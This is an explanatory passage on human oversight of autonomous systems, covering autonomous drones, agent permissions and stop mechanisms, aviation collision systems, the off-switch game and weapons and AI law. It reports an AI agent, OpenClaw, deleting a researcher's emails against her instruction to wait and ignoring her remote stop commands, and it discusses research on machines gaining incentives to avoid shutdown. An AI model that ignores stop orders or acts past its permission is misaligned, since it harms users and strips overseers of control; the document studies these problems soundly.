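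Navigation errors reduce how much of a map's permitted area a drone can safely use. A drone whose position estimate could be wrong by 100 metres should stay at least that far inside a cell's boundary. In a square cell one kilometre wide, that leaves a square 800 metres wide, or 64% of the area.

A more serious objection is that maps become outdated. If civilians enter the empty cell at three o'clock, the drone may keep attacking there until four. A commander with a working link could send a new map, but the map was loaded beforehand mainly because the link might fail. Carey acknowledges that keeping the classifications right as the battle moves is "the real work".

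Smaller cells and shorter periods would help, but they would require more decisions. Dividing 100 square kilometres into one-kilometre cells with two-hour periods requires 1,200 classifications a day, which would take one officer 20 hours at a minute each. Carey would welcome software that drafts the maps once it can do so better than people, but an officer who approves hundreds of drafted cells faces the same fatigue and automation bias as one who approves hundreds of targets.

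Opponents will also adapt. An enemy that works out which cells allow autonomous attacks could fill them with decoys and move its own troops next to the hospital. In the Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej points out that camouflage and electronic warfare can distort a weapon's sensor data. She adds that certification loses value if a weapon keeps learning in use, so the ratings that Carey's map depends on can become outdated too.

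### Drones without a link in Ukraine

Two reports from the summer of 2026 describe drones in Ukraine that attacked with no link to an operator.

In June, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that in a test two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searches for targets and attacks them. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

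According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), an article on a Lithuanian news site, the drones were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes before searching. They sent back no video. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found casualties, which Kokhanovskyy said included a couple of soldiers and a truck. He had supplied the technology but was not present, and Ukraine's defence ministry didn't answer questions about the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the account as unconfirmed.

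The other report concerns a Russian drone attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, writes that people programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there, probably propane tanks. Kramer's account relies on Ukrainian officers and experts who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

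| Claim | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine tested autonomous drones in 2024 | The supplier's account | No official confirmation |
| Those drones killed soldiers | A later inspection by piloted drones | Inferred, with no recording of the attack |
| Russian drones used in Zaporizhzhia carried Nvidia computers | Reporters photographed two, and Nvidia identified the model | Confirmed for the two drones that officials showed |
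| The drone that killed three people had no link and chose its own target | Ukrainian officials and experts, who cite missing antennas, radio silence and the drone's code | No independent confirmation |

If the account of the Ukrainian test is right, whoever launched the drones made a single judgement that anything the drones found anywhere in the area would be an enemy. This resembles laying a minefield, except that the drones' batteries soon run out.

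The Zaporizhzhia case reveals less about machine judgement than the headlines suggest. People chose to attack a petrol station, and by Kramer's account the drone hit a wall on the way there. The deaths may therefore have resulted from a human choice of target and a navigation error, and the AI may not have selected any target. Restricting the drone to a smaller area would not have helped, because its area was already limited to the petrol station. If the drone had no antenna, however, nobody could have diverted it when people came near.

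These may not be the first attacks of their kind. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a data link, but Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) notes that the panel's report does not make clear whether the drones killed anyone.

Ukraine's current rules are also unclear. Industry sources told reporters in June that the government bans AI from the final stage of an attack. But Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Both statements can be true only if the ban exempts tests or has changed.

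### Expiring permissions for AI agents

The company can set similar limits on its server agent. It can restrict the agent to a workspace, such as one directory, and make its permission expire at six o'clock. If a client sues the company the next morning, the agent can't act on a permission from before the lawsuit.

Such limits hinder agents more as they take on longer tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 60-minute tasks half the time, and that Claude Opus 4.5 could do the same for 320-minute tasks. It later gave a minimum of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but cautions that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

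If an agent worked for 16 hours on permissions that lasted an hour, someone would have to renew them 15 times, and would probably read the last few requests less carefully than the first. A company could reduce the number of renewals by letting permission to read files last all week while keeping the one-hour limit on permission to delete them.

METR's hours, however, measure how long a task takes a human, and an agent may finish much sooner. Suppose an agent completes a 16-hour task in two hours and takes an action every five seconds. A one-hour permission then covers 720 actions and half the task. A time limit protects against changes in the outside world, such as the lawsuit, but does little to limit how many mistakes a fast agent can make within that time. To limit those mistakes, the company could also cap deletions at 50, regardless of how much time remains.

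A permission can also expire partway through a task. If the agent has moved only half of a project's files when its one-hour permission ends, the project may not work until someone moves the rest. The agent needs a safe state to return to, such as one with every file back in its original place.

An agent's ability to handle longer tasks doesn't justify longer permissions either, because a more capable agent doesn't automatically learn that a client has sued. The company could instead make a permission lapse after a relevant event, such as someone opening the folder or the legal department marking it for preservation. The agent could then work longer without interruption, but only the events that somebody thought to list would stop it.

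## Stopping, overriding and deciding who has the last word

When something happens that nobody planned for, somebody may have to stop the machine while it is running.

### What a stop needs

A stop works only if the signal reaches the machine, the machine responds to it, the stop takes effect before the harm occurs, and the machine ends up in a safe state, meaning the condition chosen to do the least harm.

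An employee can stop the server agent by pressing a stop button or typing "stop" into the chat. The button can make the harness, the program that runs the model, end the job whatever the model is doing. A typed message works only if the model reads it and acts on it, and the model may not read it until it has finished a batch of commands. Either kind of stop must also end anything the agent has started, since a separate script that deletes files, for example, may keep running after the agent ends.

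Designers also have to decide what the machine should do when its connection fails. If it stops only on command, it will keep going. Designers can instead use a heartbeat, a signal the machine must keep receiving to continue. Suppose the harness should receive one every second and the network loses 1 in 100 at random. An agent that stops after one missing signal will stop unnecessarily about 864 times a day. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, that falls to about once every twelve days, but the agent can keep deleting files for about three seconds after the connection breaks. Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so an agent that waits for three would make false stops more often than once every twelve days.

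### The agent in the inbox

The safety researcher in Yan's example, whose agent ignored "confirm before acting", was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 23 February 2026 she posted on X that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had been deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages when she connected it to her main one.

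Yue used her phone to send the agent commands to stop, but it carried on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*.

In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suggested that the size of the inbox had triggered context compaction. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job it replaces earlier text with a summary. If the summary left out her instruction to wait, the agent no longer had that instruction. She had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but wasn't sure whether she had missed any.

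These details come from Yue, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. It is unclear from her account whether the commands from her phone arrived late or arrived but had no effect. Either way, her remote stop failed, and she had to go to the computer. An agent that deletes one email a second would delete 90 during a walk of a minute and a half.

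If compaction caused the problem, the weeks on the small test inbox couldn't have revealed it, because that inbox would not have filled the agent's context. A stop therefore needs testing under the load the machine will face in use.

### When standing still is dangerous

A factory arm can usually stop where it is, but how it stops still matters. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting the power at once and braking under power before cutting it. The first suits an arm that might hit someone, but it may cause a heavy arm without good brakes to sag or drop its load.

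An aircraft must keep moving to stay in the air, so its safe state has to be a kind of flight that ends in a landing. The table shows typical arrangements.

| Machine | If it halts on the spot | What it can do when it loses contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory arm | Stands still, perhaps with someone trapped | Brake, then cut the power |
| Driverless lorry | Blocks a motorway lane | Pull off the road and park |
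| Small drone | Falls | Hover, return to its launch point or land |
| Large unmanned aircraft | Falls | Fly a preset route, circle, then land |
| Server agent | May leave a job half done | Finish or undo the current step, then wait |

Each response to a lost link relies on something that may also have failed. A drone can't fly home if jamming has cut off its satellite navigation as well as its radio link. In war, an enemy who knows that a drone turns back when it loses contact can send it home by jamming the link. The designer could program the drone to continue its attack instead, but then the operator couldn't call off the attack once the link was jammed.

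### When two aircraft are about to collide

Sometimes there are only seconds to act, and a machine has better information than any person involved. Airliners carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for when two aircraft may collide. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will come closest. Above 20,000 feet, it alerts the crew to traffic when less than 48 seconds remain, and at 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

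TCAS does not fly the aircraft. Its designers assumed that pilots would respond at once and reach 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without asking air traffic control. If one crew climbed and the other descended at that rate for 30 seconds, each would move 750 feet, putting 1,500 feet between them. If both climbed or both descended, the distance between them would barely change.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling the airspace alone and dividing his attention between two screens. The times below come from the FAA's case study and *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

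| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises "climb"; crew has begun to descend | TCAS advises "descend"; captain complies |
| 33 | Copilot says that TCAS says "climb"; the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | Descending |
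| 29 | Controller repeats the order | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | Descending |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued the Boeing an advisory to descend, because the system did not send its advisories to the ground. The Boeing crew's radio report was garbled when it reached him, and it came while another aircraft was calling on his other frequency. He had also told the Tupolev crew that the conflicting traffic was at their two o'clock, on the right, when the Boeing was on their left.

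Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority, while the Boeing operator's manual instructed crews to follow TCAS even if it contradicted the controller. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control in one place but required an immediate response to it in another.

The two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002 because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The FAA points out that they would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Following the controller alone would probably have worked too. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had flown the same path, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. In Japan in January 2001, a Boeing 747 descended on a controller's mistaken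 order while its TCAS advised a climb, and the other aircraft descended on TCAS advice. The pilots could see each other and narrowly avoided a collision, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if controllers tell them otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous. In March 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, adopted changes that stressed following TCAS advisories and never manoeuvring against them. The changes applied from 27 November that year.

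The new rule gives TCAS priority because it has better information for this one task. TCAS has data on what it has advised the other aircraft to do, and it receives signals directly from that aircraft. It has no such advantage in routing traffic, so controllers kept that job. The rule depends on both crews following it, since a crew that disobeys can fly into one that complies. Engineers have reduced this risk since 2008 with TCAS version 7.1, which can reverse its advice in more cases where two aircraft are climbing or descending together.

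### When the pilot can't respond

TCAS needs a conscious pilot. Fighter pilots can black out in a hard turn, when blood drains from the brain, or lose track of which way is up. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is built to take control in these cases.

On the F-16 and F-35, the software compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it starts a recovery at the last moment when a crash can still be avoided, then hands control back once the aircraft is on a safe path. On the F-22, the software doesn't use a terrain map and relies on a minimum altitude set by the pilot. Pilots don't have to approve a recovery, but Defence Blog notes that they can override it. In the F-16, they do this with a paddle switch on the control stick.

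Auto GCAS takes over late by design. Air Combat Command's listed requirements include that it activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. If it took over earlier, it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, giving them good reason to switch it off. In March 2021, an F-22 pilot looking for another aircraft during a practice dogfight went into a dive over the Pacific. Auto GCAS took over at 4,520 feet, with the aircraft's nose 42 degrees down and its speed about 800 mph. On a straight path, the aircraft would have hit the water in about six seconds, and a person would have needed to notice, understand and act within a fraction of that time.

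The latest official count, given by the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety in *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022), is 15 people saved by automatic ground collision avoidance. This appears to add the three F-22 incidents the Safety Center recognises to the 12 pilots credited, along with 11 aircraft, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. An Air Force account from May 2026, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, describes upgrades to the F-16 system but does not update the count.

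Counting saves takes judgement, because nobody can know what would have happened without the software. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts only one of the three F-22 cases as a save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In one of the other two, in 2016, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered by hand. Even on the strictest count, the system has saved about a dozen people who probably couldn't have saved themselves.

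Pilots must follow TCAS by rule even though it can't move the controls, whereas Auto GCAS moves the controls itself but lets a conscious pilot cancel what it does. Being able to cancel makes this arrangement safer than the original MCAS, which pushed the nose down again after pilots countered it. Pilots disliked Auto GCAS at first, but a Safety Center engineer told Cremedas that many now ask when their aircraft will get it.

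### The off-switch game

Auto GCAS has a narrow job, so its designers could decide beforehand when it should override the pilot. A machine with broader tasks may have to work out for itself whether to defer to a person. Being shut down would prevent a machine from reaching its goal, so a machine that pursues only that goal has a reason to avoid it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) models a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot has the same objective as the person but is uncertain whether the action serves it.

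Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A perfect judge would allow every good action and stop every bad one, so deferring to that judge is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision contains information it lacks. If the judge errs in a fraction e of cases of either kind, deferring is worth

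0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring to a human is better than acting at once only if the human's error rate, e, is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot assigns probability p to the action being good, it should defer only if e is below 1 − p, the estimated probability that acting would be wrong.

Real reviewers often make more mistakes of one kind than the other. The table uses approval rates from experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Anthropic, with the same invented stakes. The false-alarm rate of Anthropic's testers is unknown, so the table assumes they never refused a safe command.

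| Judge | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Value of deferring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |
| Hossain's participants, facts organised by consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 4.2 |
| Hossain's participants, conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 3.3 |
| Anthropic's testers | 100% (assumed) | 86.4% | 2.5 |
| None; the robot acts at once | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |

Even the testers add a little value. But if a bad action carried a penalty of 100 instead of 10, deferring to the best of these human reviewers would be worth −4.5, and the robot would do better to switch itself off without asking.

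The original paper noted that the robot has less reason to defer when people make mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli and colleagues showed that a robot can serve an imperfect person better by inferring what they want than by obeying every order. They also found that this advantage can disappear when the robot's model of the person is wrong, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

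Ryan Carey objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot can lose its incentive to defer if programmers make a mistake in its beliefs or goals. In the example, a programming error might make the robot 99% sure that the action is good, when the true figure is still 60%. It will then defer only to a judge who errs less than 1% of the time. If the judge errs 5% of the time, the robot will ignore them and get 2 on average instead of 5.5. Carey wants shutdown to depend on something easier to check, such as one small verified module. To guard against false certainty, Stuart Russell proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines be designed never to completely rule out a preference people might have, though this helps only if the designers get that part right.

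Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. This does no harm if the robot has learned correctly, but people want an off switch mainly for cases where it hasn't.

The game also assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot about the action. Garber and colleagues (2024), including Russell, dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that a robot with private information may do best to avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. Überlingen is a case of this kind, since the controller gave a sensible order without knowing what TCAS had told the Boeing. Garber and colleagues also found that letting the two communicate never makes the best achievable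 result worse, but that limited communication can make the robot defer less.

### The right to stop and the power to stop

A person can have formal authority to stop a machine but lack the practical power to do so, which requires knowing that something is wrong and having a stop that works in time. Some people have part of that power but lack the authority.

| Person | Allowed to intervene? | Able to intervene? |
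| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer Yue | Yes, it was her inbox | Not from her phone |
| Controller in Zurich | Yes | Had a radio, but noticed the conflict too late |
| Controller in Karlsruhe, Germany | Only after coordinating with Zurich | Saw the conflict and could have broadcast a warning |
| Tupolev copilot | Had no official role on that flight | Could only speak up |
| Unconscious fighter pilot | Yes | No |

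The controller in Karlsruhe had a working collision alarm, which went off about two minutes before the crash and gave him more time than anyone else involved. The rules required him to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside his area. He spent the time trying to phone Zurich, but maintenance had disabled its main telephone lines. He could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency instead.

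These gaps need different fixes. Yue needed a remote stop that worked without the agent's cooperation, and the Karlsruhe controller needed permission to bypass Zurich when nobody answered, so telling either of them that they were in charge would not have helped.

The company with the server agent can measure how many files the agent would delete between someone noticing a problem and the agent stopping. It can run the agent at full load on a copy of the server, have an employee who isn't expecting a test try to stop it from home, and count the files deleted after the employee first notices a problem.

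## What law and policy require, and who answers for the outcome

The company with the server agent can decide for itself how closely to supervise it. Governments have written rules on human control of weapons, automated cars and AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, but few of those rules require a human in the loop.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on weapons that choose their own targets is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Like the 2012 version it replaced, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a US government paper from August 2018, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

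Judgment in this sense covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and nobody has to exercise it at the moment of attack. For example, a commander might send twenty drones to destroy the radars at an enemy airbase, after checking that the attack is lawful and the drones are reliable. The commander has exercised judgment even if the drones then select their targets with nobody watching. The directive therefore permits weapons with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of it. Ahead of its release, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

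Most of the requirements apply before anyone uses the weapon. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input. If its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, it needs testing again. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

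Some weapons escape the senior review, and some systems escape the directive altogether.

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile that homes in on a tank the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while the crew supervises | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, if it only defends against sudden attacks |
| Munition that searches an area for radars by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
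| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |
| Separate software that recommends targets to an officer | Outside the directive | No |

The first missile is treated lightly because a person chose its target, which is a weak reason if that person simply chose whatever the software ranked first. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. Similarly, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

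Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons. Its central phrase is hard to enforce because a commander can nearly always argue that the level of judgment was appropriate. The requirements on testing and on time and area are easier to enforce because a weapon can clearly fail them.

### A revision that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. No revised version appears to have been made public by December 2026, so the 2023 wording still seems to apply. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recommended updating the directive's definitions rather than starting again.

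The Pentagon has changed its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg reporters saw the unpublished revision, which the department approved in April. Their account, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes a chapter on future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The planners thus expect to move people from in the loop to on the loop, and they add that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

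A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is consistent with the doctrine, since the official described current practice and the chapter is about the future. But the directive would not prevent the Pentagon from abandoning that practice.

According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it in any way the Pentagon deemed lawful, and sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier order to make all vendors accept "any lawful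 use" of their models. US policy does not ban weapons with a human out of the loop, so lawful use can include them.

### Meaningful human control

In 2013, Richard Moyes and his British organisation Article 36, which campaigns on weapons, proposed a different standard: "meaningful human control" over every individual attack. The people responsible would need enough information about the target and its surroundings and would have to answer for the result. Someone would also have to take a positive step to start the attack.

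Moyes developed the idea with the scholar Heather Roff. Their 2016 paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, starts from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer signals isn't really in control. The standard therefore has to exclude both cases.

Roff understands control as rules and processes rather than physical control of the weapon. An army has never physically controlled a bullet after a soldier fires it, but it controls the use of bullets by training soldiers, issuing rules of engagement, supervising units and punishing those who break the law. Roff and Moyes therefore look for control before a war, during attacks and after them. They might accept a well-tested weapon that nobody can recall, depending on the rest of these rules and processes.

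They also want to stop commanders from defining "attack" too broadly. If a month of strikes counted as one attack, a single decision could cover thousands of targets. A person should therefore make a new legal judgement before a machine moves from one attack to another.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini doubt that one standard could suit every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they adapt a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

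| Level | Who does what | Human's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | In the loop |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | In the loop |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | On the loop |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within goals set at the start | Out of the loop |

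Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the highest levels of human control the default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. For example, defences against incoming missiles could run at level 4 because they attack objects and there is little time for approval. The person has to be able to catch the machine's mistakes, bear responsibility and make the moral decision to use force, so the right level depends on how much each of these matters in a given use.

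This approach handles the difference between a missile defence and a weapon that hunts people better than a single rule would. But the level alone is a poor measure of the quality of control. An officer at level 3 with twenty seconds per target may prevent fewer mistakes than a supervisor at level 4 with a clear view and a working abort button. States would have to agree on training, information and time as well as levels.

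### The case for a human decision on each attack

Other critics of autonomous weapons reject most exceptions. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the laws of war assume a human decision-maker, much as a criminal trial does. An attacker must judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that balance can change after launch.

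There is also a moral argument that doesn't depend on whether machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, warned in a 2013 report that machines might treat people as targets without any human considering whether they should die.

Defenders of autonomy reply that war has never met this standard. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it, and a person approving a strike may see only a box on a screen. People already fall short of the standard, which is a poor reason to drop it for new weapons, but it does mean that an approval click for each attack wouldn't satisfy Asaro or Heyns. The person would need enough time and information to refuse, which would slow attacks down.

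Their argument is strongest for weapons that attack people. It is much weaker for a gun that shoots down missiles, because the target carries no people and a delay could kill the crew. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, makes a similar distinction. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

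### What the Geneva conference decided

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Their Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate for a binding treaty.

The members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The group had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference.

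About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. A proposal by seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, to start formal treaty negotiations failed for this reason. Several formal meetings were also cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, diplomats said in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

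Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before.

Both reactions are reasonable, because the members agreed to write something without committing to obey it. In the meantime, the existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons. Governments that want more could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. No single country could block that treaty, but the United States and Russia never joined it.

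### Responding to reasons and tracing responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control for any automated system by setting two conditions.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. One way to check this is to change a relevant fact and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, if a lawsuit is a reason to keep a contract, starting a lawsuit should stop the system from deleting that contract.

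*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

"The system" includes the people who operate it, so an approver can supply a response that the software lacks. The table shows how both conditions apply to people in different positions.

| Person | Tracking | Tracing |
| --- | --- | --- |
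| Approver who sees only "Delete old_projects? Yes / No" | Fails, because neither the agent nor the approver connects the folder with the lawsuit | Fails for the approver, who can't tell what the deletion will do |
| Watcher in the Uber car in Tempe | Fails, because neither the car nor the operator responded to the pedestrian in time | Largely met, because the operator knew she had to watch |
| Absent designers of the original MCAS | Fails, because the program responded to a faulty sensor when the aircraft wasn't close to stalling | Doubtful, because they understood the program but misjudged how pilots would cope |
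| Absent designers of Auto GCAS | Met in its narrow task, because the program responds to the ground and to the pilot's override | Met, if the engineers and commanders understand its limits |

A designer therefore need not be present to be in control, and presence alone does not put an approver in control. An approver who saw the contract and knew about the lawsuit could meet both conditions, as could a watcher with enough time and a working stop button.

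The conditions are less useful when people's reasons conflict. The head of the office wants to save money and the legal department wants to keep documents, so the agent can't respond fully to both. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) later distinguished reasons close to an action, such as a driver's wish to overtake, from more distant ones, such as society's interest in safe roads. This distinction helps describe the conflict, but someone still has to decide which reasons take priority.

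### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the law classes as high-risk, such as software for choosing job applicants or assessing whether people can repay loans. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

| Who | What they have to do or be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| Provider, the company that develops the system | Make effective oversight possible, build tools for it into the system where feasible, and identify measures for the deployer to take |
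| Deployer, the organisation that uses it | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the instructions and monitor the system |
| Overseer, the person assigned to the job | Understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely |

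The deployer's duties come mainly from Article 26. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For most systems, nobody has to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate.

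Suppose a company uses software to rank 400 job applicants and shows a recruiter the top 20. She can reject any of them or switch the software off, but if it wrongly ranks an excellent candidate 212th, she won't see the mistake and so has no reason to override it. Reading all 400 applications at three minutes each would take 20 hours. Reading a random sample of 20 from the 380 applications she wasn't shown would take an hour and might reveal a common fault, though probably not a rare one. Article 14 would support giving her a tool to draw such a sample, but doesn't specifically require one.

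The duty on automation bias is also limited, because the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias but doesn't have to show that they resist it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a recruiter who has a training certificate but only ten minutes to review 20 candidates will probably still accept the ranking.

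These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

### Oversight that excuses a bad system

The researcher Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required meaningful human input.

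Green points to research in which people did not reliably judge the quality of algorithmic advice or correct its errors. If people can't do this, a policy that relies on them to oversee an algorithm doesn't make it safe. The policy may still make the algorithm acceptable to the public, because the agency can point to an official who has the final say. The agency can then adopt a system it might otherwise have had to reject, and blame the official when the system fails.

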